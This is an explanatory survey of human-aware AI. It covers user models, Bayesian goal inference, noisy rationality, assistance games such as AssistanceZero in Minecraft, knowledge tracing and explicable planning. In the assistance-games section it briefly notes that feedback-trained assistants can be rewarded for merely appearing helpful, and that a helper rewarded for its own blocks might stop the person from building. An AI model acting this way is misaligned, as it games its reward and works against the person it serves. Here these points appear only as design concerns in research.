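# Human-aware AI: systems that model the people they work with

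## What makes an AI system human-aware

Human-aware artificial intelligence (AI) is an approach to designing AI systems that takes account of the people who will use, oversee or work beside them. Most of these systems have a user model, a representation of what a person wants, knows, can do or is likely to do next. The term "human-aware" comes from robotics research of the mid-2000s and now covers rescue robots, decision-support software and assistants that run on language models. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions.

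### An assistant that has to choose when to act

An early program called LookOut shows what a human-aware system needs to know about a person. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes the program, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook email program that helped people enter meetings in their calendars. When a user opened a message, LookOut could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted to schedule something, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment unprompted. The user probably wants the calendar for a message proposing lunch next Thursday but not for a newsletter. Many messages are less clear, and a wrong guess wastes the user's time.

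LookOut began with a text classifier, which had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. From the words in the message (the evidence, *E*) it estimated the probability *p* that the user had the goal *G* of using the calendar. Horvitz then gave each combination of action and goal a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utility of acting is

$$eu(A|E) = p \cdot u(A,G) + (1-p) \cdot u(A,\neg G)$$

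where $u(A,G)$ is the value of acting when the user wants it and $u(A,\neg G)$ the value of acting when the user does not. Doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same shape, and the best choice is whichever option scores highest.

Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 otherwise, doing nothing is worth the reverse, and asking is worth 0.8 either way, because a question always takes a little attention. The expected utilities of acting, doing nothing and asking are then *p*, 1 − *p* and 0.8, so LookOut should stay silent when *p* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when it is above 0.8. If the user is deep in other work, a needless question might be worth only 0.6. Asking is then best only when *p* is between one third and three quarters, so LookOut should now stay silent between 0.2 and one third, where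 it would previously have asked.

Horvitz also measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. The time rose with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, so he had LookOut wait longer before making an offer when the message was longer. Users could set the two thresholds themselves.

Designers of language-model assistants face the same choice today and express it mathematically in much the same way. *PASK* (2026) defines a proactive assistant's goal as finding the policy that maximizes help minus a weighted penalty for interruption, summed over time. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the system may meet. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good results.

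The burden that an agent's questions place on a user is hard to measure, and counting the questions misses much of it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is hardly worth asking, for example because the user has already given the answer. In tests of eight language models on customer-service tasks, a limit of one to three questions per task cut this score by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task reward they had received with unlimited questions. When human annotators compared two conversations with the same number of questions, they picked the one with the higher score as more effortful 75% of the time. But the customers in the main tests were simulated by another language model, so the results are better evidence of how agents ask questions than of how much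 questioning people will tolerate.

People may also want more control than a single "how proactive" setting gives them. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built a browser assistant that follows a user's screen, speech and clicks and chooses between staying silent, asking a question and helping directly. In staged sessions, some of the 16 participants left all its channels of perception open but restricted it to asking questions or staying silent. They were more comfortable with it gathering information about them than acting on that information.

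### A definition that turns on the design

LookOut is a clear case of a human-aware system. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) reviews two decades of the term's use and proposes a two-part definition. The designers must explicitly acknowledge that the system will interact with people at some point in its life, and this expectation must shape the design by leading them to consider whether and how to model those people. Contact with people would be too weak a test on its own, since even a Mars rover has some. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, falls outside the definition because its makers set out to solve a scientific problem, and interaction with users did not drive the design.

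A designer may think about the users, decide that the system needs no explicit model of them, and still end up with a human-aware system. The label therefore describes how a system came about at least as much as how it works. If two teams wrote the same program but only one had thought about its users, only that team's system would be human-aware.

AI systems often have assumptions about people built into their design rather than represented in a separate component. Tulli and colleagues reviewed 46 papers from four AI conferences, published between 2020 and 2023, and found that most included no explicit representation of anyone's mental state but relied on built-in assumptions that partly served the same purpose. One planning method, for instance, produced several different plans to cover preferences it had no way to determine.

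Built-in assumptions can be wrong. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, whose design seemed to assume that a driver could return to full alertness and take over whenever the car met a situation it could not handle. This led to catastrophic failures. Tulli and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a system is human-aware from how well it does this, and they consider studies with human participants the most reliable way to assess how well it does. Only a handful of the 46 papers included such a study.

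Human-aware AI is easily confused with several related terms. Human-centred AI emphasises the user's experience. Its designers attend to needs, preferences and values, but the product may contain no detailed model of how people behave, so a calendar with large, well-tested buttons would qualify. Human-compatible AI names a group of problems, mainly in safety and ethics. Human-in-the-loop AI includes a person in the machine's operation. In older systems the person stepped in to make decisions, and in more recent ones the person helps a learning system to learn. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, argues that the older systems mostly used people as a crutch for the machine's limitations, requiring people to be "AI-aware" when the AI should have been human-aware.

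These terms overlap in practice. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes person and machine as two cognitive agents in a joint system, with the person in the lead. A system built this way could easily count as human-aware too.

### The models and their symbols

Kambhampati starts from how two people work on a shared task. Each forms a rough model of the other's goals and abilities and uses it to coordinate with them. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and predict their behaviour from them. A well-known test of it in children uses a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. A child who answers "in the basket" understands that Sally will act on her own belief, even though it is now false.

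A machine that works with people needs something similar, which Kambhampati describes as a small set of models. Each model includes goals, capabilities and knowledge of the task. In his example, a robot searches a building after a disaster while a human commander is elsewhere. Both start with the same map, but the robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest path.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the search |
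|---|---|---|
| $M^R$ | The machine's own model | Debris blocks the short path |
| $M^H$ | The person's own model | The commander wants the injured found, and has the old map |
| $\widetilde{M}_r^H$ | The machine's estimate of the person's model | The robot's record of the commander's goals and abilities |
| $M_h^R$ | The person's model of the machine | The commander expects the robot to take the short path |
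| $\widetilde{M}_h^R$ | The machine's estimate of the person's model of the machine | The robot's record that the commander expects this |

*R* stands for robot and *H* for human. The raised letter shows whom the model is about, the lowered letter shows who holds it, and the wavy line marks an estimate. Sreedharan and colleagues also distinguish executable models from expectations. $M^R$ and $M^H$ are executable, meaning that the robot or the person can actually carry out a plan that fits them. The models that each side holds of the other are only expectations. For example, the commander can expect the robot to go down a corridor that no robot could now get through.

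The machine can use $\widetilde{M}_r^H$ to help people and $\widetilde{M}_h^R$ to avoid baffling them. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot that clears a heavy object from a hallway because its model of its partner includes what the partner can lift. Later it leaves a medical kit in the corridor it expects the partner to take. With $\widetilde{M}_h^R$, the robot in the blocked building can either clear the debris and go the way the commander expects (explicable behaviour) or take a detour and tell the commander about the debris (model reconciliation).

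Chakraborti and colleagues call an agent proactive if it models other people's minds, and social if it also models what those people think of it. By these definitions, LookOut was proactive because it estimated what its users wanted. Horvitz doesn't describe it estimating what users believed it could do, as a social agent would.

Whether a machine with such models "has" a theory of mind is disputed. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents should learn "mental world models" of their users' beliefs, goals and even emotions, and notes that current models are limited at reasoning about other minds. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that AI systems build statistical models that predict behaviour, that good collaboration depends on people and machines adapting to each other, and that pretending the machine has a theory of mind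 may get in the way. For design, the gap is smaller than it sounds, because an estimate of what the commander believes is useful to the robot whatever one calls it. Tulli and colleagues use "model" only as a convenient way to talk about what an agent acts on, and make no claim about real cognitive processes in people or machines. The sceptics also argue that a good score on a false-belief test is weak evidence of how a system will do on a shared project, and this point is harder to dismiss.

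### What the person is there to do

The models do not all matter equally, and which of them matters most depends on the person's role. Tulli and colleagues distinguish three.

A supervisor or teacher watches the machine and corrects it. $M_h^R$ matters most here, since a supervisor who is mistaken about what information the machine has will give it useless feedback. For example, the commander who has not heard about the debris might order the robot back to the short path. A teammate works alongside the machine towards a common goal and has to anticipate its moves while planning their own, so $M_h^R$ and $M^H$ both matter. An end user mainly receives a service, as LookOut's users did, and there $M^H$ matters most. The same person can fill more than one of these roles. Tulli and colleagues also list a hostile counterpart for each role, in which the person is an attacker, a rival or a target.

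They then divide what can be modeled about a person into knowledge, inference and vocabulary. Knowledge is the content of the models above, which is what the commander believes about the building and the robot. Inference is what a person can work out from that knowledge. People's reasoning is limited, so a commander with a perfect map may still fail to find the best route through forty rooms under pressure. Vocabulary is the set of terms the person uses to think about the task. If the commander thinks of "the east stairwell" and the robot stores grid coordinates, communication can fail even when both have the same facts.

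A large majority of the 46 papers in the review dealt with knowledge, mostly the person's own goals and preferences. Few addressed inference, and even fewer addressed vocabulary. Work on $M_h^R$, the person's model of the machine, was also clearly scarce. This gap is striking because $M_h^R$ distinguishes the framework from ordinary prediction of what a customer wants. Tulli and colleagues admit that these findings call for caution, because they searched four conferences by keyword and left out the robotics and multi-agent venues where they would expect to find more teammates and supervisors.

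### Where the idea came from

Researchers argued for designing systems this way before the term "human-aware AI" existed. Kambhampati traces his theme to Barbara Grosz, whose 1994 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence was about collaborative systems. Grosz argued that designers have to build the ability to collaborate into a system from the start because they cannot add it later.

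Horvitz's paper responded to a debate among interface researchers in the 1990s. Some wanted software agents that would sense what a user was doing and act on the user's behalf, while others wanted better tools for people to control directly. Horvitz proposed a "mixed-initiative" design, in which either the user or the program may take the next step, and listed twelve principles for it. Several are based on the assumption that the program will often be wrong. Users should be able to dismiss it easily, and it should do less when it is unsure. For example, if LookOut could not find a definite date in a message, it could open the calendar at the right week and leave the rest to the user.

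The word "human-aware" entered regular use in robotics, which Tulli and colleagues credit to Alami, Clodic and colleagues at a laboratory in Toulouse. Their *Task planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2005) described a robot that would plan for both itself and the person. Each had a set of possible actions, and each action had a cost based on how difficult or pleasant it was to perform. Situations that a person would find unacceptable carried an extra cost. When planning its movements, the robot would look for a short, clear path, but it would also keep a safe distance from people and stay where they could see it, since a robot that appears suddenly from behind an obstacle frightens them. This went beyond the group's own museum guide robot, Rackham, which still ran on fixed event-driven routines and did not reason about human behaviour. A year later, *Toward Human-Aware Robot Task Planning*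 presented first results from "human-aware" planners for tasks and for motion.

Kambhampati presented the idea to the whole field in his own presidential address to the association in 2018. He observed that AI's celebrated successes had come either far from people, as with the Mars rovers, or in contests against them, as with the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. This was partly because researchers worried that building systems to work with people was a form of cheating, since the people might be doing most of the intelligent work. He thought that more capable machines had made this worry less pressing.

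### The claim, and how to measure it

All this work rests on the claim that designers should build AI from the beginning around the people it will work with. Kambhampati argues that an interface added at the end comes too late, because models of people affect almost every part of an intelligent system, from what it has to sense to how it predicts the effects of its actions and chooses among them. But people have learned to live with the quirks of most tools, and perhaps a capable enough system needs only to be good at its task while its users adapt. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) also point out in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* that a machine that models a person's mental state leaves that person open to manipulation. The claim holds only if systems designed this way produce better results with real people, by a wide enough margin to justify the extra work and the risk.

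"Better results" can mean two things here. Augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that a person with AI performs better than either the person or the AI alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 X-rays correctly and an AI system reads 88 correctly. If the radiologist gets 85 right with the system's help, that is augmentation but not synergy, because the system alone would have gotten three more right. If the radiologist gets 92 right with the system's help, that is synergy.

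How much synergy is possible depends on complementary strengths, meaning differences in the errors that the person and the machine make or in the information they have. The radiologist made 20 errors and the system made 12. If the radiologist also misread all 12 of the X-rays that the system got wrong, choosing between their two answers can get at most 88 of the 100 right. If they share only 5 errors, choosing the correct answer whenever either of them has it would get 95 right.

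## Inferring a person's goals, preferences and knowledge

To improve on what a person would do alone, a machine needs some idea of what that person is trying to do and what they already know. People rarely state all of this, so the machine has to infer part of it from what they do and say. In most systems that do this, the designer makes an assumption about how a person with a given goal or skill would behave. The system then observes the person and puts more weight on the goals or skills that would have made their behaviour likely.

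### From an action to a goal

The system revises its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. If $\theta$ is a possible goal and $a$ is the action the person took, then

$$P(\theta|a) = \frac{P(a|\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a|\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The prior, $P(\theta)$, is how probable the goal seemed before the action. The likelihood, $P(a|\theta)$, is how probable the action would be for someone with that goal. The result, $P(\theta|a)$, is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation.

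LookOut, the email program described earlier, got its probability more directly, from a classifier that Horvitz trained on past messages. The program kept learning by recording whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. This method suits a single goal that comes up many times a week. But a rescue robot may have to recognise a goal it has never seen anyone pursue, so its designer needs a general account of how goals lead to actions.

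The usual account is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(a|\theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a,\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(a',\theta))}$$

$Q(a,\theta)$ is the value of action $a$ to someone with goal $\theta$, including what it makes possible later, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes the two extremes. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the person chooses at random, so the action gives the system no information about the goal. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the person takes only the best action, choosing evenly among any that tie.

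Suppose the rescue robot sees a paramedic turn left at a junction. The paramedic may be heading for an injured person in the east wing (goal A) or for a store of medical supplies (goal B), and the robot initially treats both as equally likely. Compared with turning right, turning left shortens the trip to the east wing by two minutes and lengthens the trip to the store by two minutes. If a minute is worth one unit, turning left is worth 2 more than turning right under goal A and 2 less under goal B.

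With $\beta = 1$, the probability of turning left is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88, for a paramedic bound for the east wing and 0.12 for one bound for the store. After the robot sees a left turn, the posterior for goal A is therefore 0.88. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two likelihoods are 0.55 and 0.45, and the same turn gives a posterior of only 0.55. Each further choice of this kind multiplies the odds on goal A by $e^{2\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 1.2 when it is 0.1.

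The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the units of $Q$. Counting each minute as ten units instead of one would have the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten.

### Acting, asking or waiting

The robot now has to decide what to do with its estimate. It could start clearing debris from the corridor to the east wing, ask the paramedic over the radio, or wait. Horvitz's method of comparing expected utilities applies directly, with $p$ as the probability of goal A:

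| Option | If goal A is right | If goal B is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the corridor | +10 | −20 | $30p - 20$ |
| Ask | +6 | −2 | $8p - 2$ |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than waiting when $p$ is above 0.25, and acting is better than asking when $p$ is above about 0.82. So after one turn, the robot with $\beta = 1$ starts clearing the corridor, while the robot with $\beta = 0.1$ asks. If it couldn't ask, the robot with $\beta = 0.1$ would have to see eight such choices before its estimate passed 0.82.

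Choosing the wrong $\beta$ can therefore lead to the wrong decision. If the paramedic's choices fit $\beta = 0.1$ but the robot assumes $\beta = 1$, the robot acts when the true probability of goal A is 0.55. Acting loses 3.5 on average, whereas asking would have gained 2.4.

As in LookOut, the thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that a user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so the program should act at a lower probability. The thresholds also depend on the penalty for a mistake. If the robot's penalty for clearing the wrong corridor were 3 instead of 20, asking would not be the best option at any value of $p$.

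The table simply gives the payoffs for asking, but a fuller method calculates them from what the answer would change. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that does this for assistants that run on language models. REVOIR uses a language model to list several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, it simulates the answer a user with each intent would give, revises the scores, and estimates how much better its response would be. It asks only if the expected result, after subtracting a penalty for reading the question and writing the reply, is better than that of responding at once.

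The question that would reduce uncertainty most isn't always the most useful one to ask. If the same response would serve for either of two things the user might have meant, learning which one they meant doesn't improve the response.

In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its total number of clarifications, including corrections, fell, while the total rose for the other methods. They also found that ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, but their answers did not consistently improve.

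Language models played all the users in these tests. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated users about which answers to accept. This agreement doesn't show how real users would respond to being questioned, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list trials with real people as a next step.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. People overvalue the near future, overestimate their control over chance events, and misjudge how moving objects behave. A system that doesn't model these tendencies will explain their effects some other way, usually by changing its estimate of what the person wants.

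Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared several kinds of simulated irrational behaviour. When the system knew which kind a person showed, irrationality sometimes made the person's preferences harder to infer and sometimes made them easier. When it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences worsened by far more than they had varied between the kinds. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that the person valued the nearby reward about as much as the distant one, or more.

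Wrong assumptions about the options open to a person can do even more harm. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't properly assess a cheaper product and buys one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case the paper considers, the person's choice is, by their true preferences, the worst of the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite preferences. If the shopper really had only one product to choose from, they would have bought it whatever their goals, so by Bayes' rule the robot should have learned nothing about those goals from the purchase.

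No model of human choice will be exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compared the assumed model of a person with the person's true behaviour and measured how far the inferred preferences were from the real ones. They proved that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred preferences, but that under some conditions the resulting errors stay small.

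In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a system can badly misjudge a person's preferences even if its model predicts their behaviour almost exactly. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person for whom this happens. The proof does so by altering the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real person would differ from the model at exactly those actions.

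The good news needs an extra assumption, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of an outcome makes some action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\theta} - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

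where $\theta^*$ stands for the true preferences, $\tilde{\theta}$ for the inferred ones, $c$ for how strongly the assumption holds, and $D$ for the average difference between the assumed and true behaviour in the situations the person actually meets. (The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.) Halving $D$ halves the largest average error that the bound allows.

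Hong and colleagues then tested this on a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad whose position the system has to infer. The ten people who played it tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and used it in place of a real player. They then gave the inference system a series of models of the player, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the system located the pad, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the result.

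This is reassuring, but the bound also assumes that the behaviour is enough to identify a single set of preferences, which is often untrue. Hong and colleagues also found simple navigation problems in which log-concavity fails. They warn that someone who relied on the bound where its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it. Their result is consistent with that of Chan and colleagues, because a model can improve steadily as it gets closer to real behaviour and still be poor if it starts far from it, as plain noisy rationality sometimes does.

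### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the machine observes while the person does the task. A person who knows that the machine is trying to help can help it in turn, for example by choosing an action that makes their goal obvious. Assistance games model this two-way interaction mathematically. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

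An assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the person knows. The two policies, $\pi_H$ for the person and $\pi_R$ for the assistant, should together maximise

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and the goal $\theta$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and $T$ is the last step.

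In an assistance game, the assistant is rewarded only if the person's real goal is met, so it has a reason to find out what that goal is, by asking if necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chat assistants on people's ratings of their responses. Because raters can be fooled, that method can reward a model for merely appearing helpful. The advantage of assistance games depends on the training process being able to score the real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for chat assistants, another language model could judge whether the task was done. If that judge made mistakes, the assistant would again have some incentive to merely appear helpful.

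Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use an example to show why it matters whether the assistant allows for deliberate signals. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two four-block shapes the person wants. One is an L, three blocks high with another at its foot, and the other is only two blocks high. They have already stacked two blocks. A person who wants the lower shape has just one good move, putting a block at the side. A person who wants the L can put a block at the side or on top, and the two moves are equally good.

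The person puts a block at the side. A robot that treats people as noisily rational but not as communicating will calculate that someone who wanted the L would have done this half the time. Even with $\beta$ set as high as one likes, the posterior for the lower shape can't exceed

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

where $b$ is its prior. If $b$ was 0.3, the ceiling is 0.46, so the robot still favours the L and puts its own block on top. Had the person put a block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and completed the L that way. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident of the L, the person can't get the lower shape whatever they do.

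The robot can avoid this problem by assuming that the person anticipates how a simple robot would read each move. Someone who wanted the L would then put a block on top, because that leaves less doubt, so a block at the side clearly indicates the lower shape. For a certain class of assistance games, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one extra round of reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy and reveals the goal in a single step. Other researchers have objected that such a robot depends more heavily on people actually choosing their actions to inform it. The reply is that the robot at least leaves the person some move that gets them what they want.

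Most assistance games are much harder to solve, because the assistant has to plan for everything it might later learn about the goal, and the possibilities soon become unmanageable. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs who play the same game many times, where the person can see something that the assistant can't. It gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair's reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction in every game, though particular games may be far easier.

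### An assistant that builds houses

Until recently, experiments on assistance games used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The pair earns one point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one point for each mistake.

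A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant would get more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

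AssistanceZero works out the person's goal separately from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. A neural network estimates how likely each type of block is at each grid position in the finished house, and predicts the person's next action. The search uses both predictions to choose a helpful action.

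The researchers compared eight simulated people for training the assistant. One, trained with reinforcement learning, approximated noisy rationality. It completed 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and it predicted people's individual actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of human players predicted actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and completed 44% in five minutes. The recordings came from only five people, over 18 sessions.

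With this simulated builder, AssistanceZero placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper placed about 3%.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times in a study. The first build was for practice. They did the other four, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they removed a block from a wall that was too high, it would remove others.

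The study is small, but it is direct evidence that inferring a goal can save real people work. However, the conditions were favourable because each participant had a complete plan that never changed, and a misplaced block was easy to remove.

### Goals that people have not settled

Outside such games, people often start work without a complete plan. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) argue that people's goals are partly hidden even from themselves, change as work goes on, and come in layers. Someone who asks for a summary of a report may be preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project, and each purpose calls for a different summary. A single fixed $\theta$ represents such goals poorly.

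Better inference would solve only part of the problem. Molinaro and colleagues cite research by Bond and colleagues (2008) in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important. They also cite a 2026 study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written, even though the AI's goals were just as relevant and better formulated. Molinaro and colleagues propose that the system suggest goals and keep an explicit record of them, which the person can correct and approve. Some chat assistants already store a user's preferences between conversations, but this proposal, which has not itself been tested in an experiment, would also record the purpose of each task.

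Another response is to avoid inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a writing and coding assistant to leave people with as many useful choices as possible. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation that a language model can predict well enough, and then stop. It supplies routine code that almost anyone in the programmer's position would want and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

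That avoids the risk of pursuing the wrong goal, but it also limits the help to what most people would want anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a loosely similar assistant in Minecraft, which built only when it could confidently predict the person's next move. It placed 2.3% of the house. The approach may do better in programming, which involves far more routine work than building a house in Minecraft.

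### Knowledge as a second hidden variable

What a person knows is hidden in much the same way as what they want, and tutoring software has long inferred it by the same rule. In the method known as knowledge tracing, the hidden variable is whether the student has mastered a particular skill. The assumed model of behaviour needs only two numbers. The slip rate, $s$, is the probability that a student who has the skill still answers wrongly, and the guess rate, $g$, is the probability that a student without it answers correctly. If $k$ is the prior probability that the student has the skill, a correct answer changes it to

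$$P(\text{skill}|\text{correct}) = \frac{k(1-s)}{k(1-s) + (1-k)g}$$

With a prior of 0.4 that the student knows the skill, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, one correct answer raises the estimate to $0.36/(0.36 + 0.12)$, or 0.75. A second would raise it to 0.93, while a wrong first answer would have lowered it to 0.08. Many versions also include a chance that the student learns the skill from the exercise. If that chance is 10%, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 0.775 before the next question.

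Slip and guess rates play the same role here as $\beta$ does for goals, and errors in them have similar effects. On a true-or-false question, the guess rate should be nearer 0.5, and the same correct answer then raises the estimate only from 0.4 to 0.55. A tutor that kept using a guess rate of 0.2 would move the student on too soon.

Goals and knowledge are also easy to mistake for each other. A paramedic who heads for a blocked corridor may want something in it, or may have an outdated map. The people who crashed the simulated spacecraft wanted to reach the pad but misjudged the physics, and a system that assumed they had perfect knowledge would have inferred the wrong location for the pad. A student who rushes through an exercise to finish early can look like one who doesn't understand it. A system can estimate goals and knowledge together, but it needs observations that would differ depending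 on which explanation is right, and asking a well-chosen question is often the easiest way to get one.

Two randomized trials reported in 2026 tested whether tutors that adapt to students improve learning, and they found gains of very different sizes. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the larger gain, from a trial of 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained more.

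In Tennessee the gains were much smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, where students used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial mathematics sessions. The estimated gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the effect of Khan Academy without AI. One likely reason is that students seldom used the tutor, and rarely had a serious mathematical conversation with it when they did.

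Both trials test a whole tutor in a particular setting, so neither can show how much an accurate estimate of the student's knowledge contributes. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons and led class discussions, and Google & Fab AI describe the teachers' role as essential. The students also worked in pairs on a shared device, so the tutor's evidence came from two people at once. To isolate the effect of the student model, researchers would have to give two groups the same tutor but let it adapt to its estimate of each student's knowledge in only one group.

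## Planning around what people expect the machine to do

A machine that has correctly worked out what a person wants can still alarm them by how it does the job. People judge a plan by what they believe about the machine and its surroundings, and if those beliefs are wrong or out of date, the best plan can look like a mistake. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. The car's sensors and steering make these moves safe, but they seem reckless to a passenger who assumes the car has only human driving skills.

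In Kambhampati's search-and-rescue case, debris blocks the short corridor that the commander still expects the robot to take. Suppose that the disaster has also knocked a gap in a wall, opening a route that the commander's old map doesn't show. Some invented travel times make the choice concrete:

| Route | On the commander's map | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 4 minutes | 16 minutes, including 12 to clear the debris |
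| Side corridor | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Through the gap | No such route | 6 minutes |

The robot's best plan is to go through the gap, but a commander following its position on the old map would think it was driving into a wall.

### Doing what the commander expects

One solution is for the robot to give up some efficiency and behave roughly as the commander expects. Kulkarni and colleagues define an explicable plan as one that reaches the goal and minimises

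$$c(\pi) + \delta(\pi, \pi_h)$$

where $c(\pi)$ is the real cost of the plan $\pi$, $\pi_h$ is the plan the person expects, and $\delta$ is the distance between the two. The machine can't simply carry out $\pi_h$, which may be very expensive or impossible.

There are several ways to measure the distance. The simplest compares the sets of actions, $A$, in the two plans:

$$\delta_A(\pi, \pi_h) = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi_h)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi_h)|}$$

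Suppose the commander expects three moves along the short corridor. The plan that clears the debris has the same three moves and one more action, so its distance from the expected plan is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. The route through the gap shares only the first move and adds two others, so its distance is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

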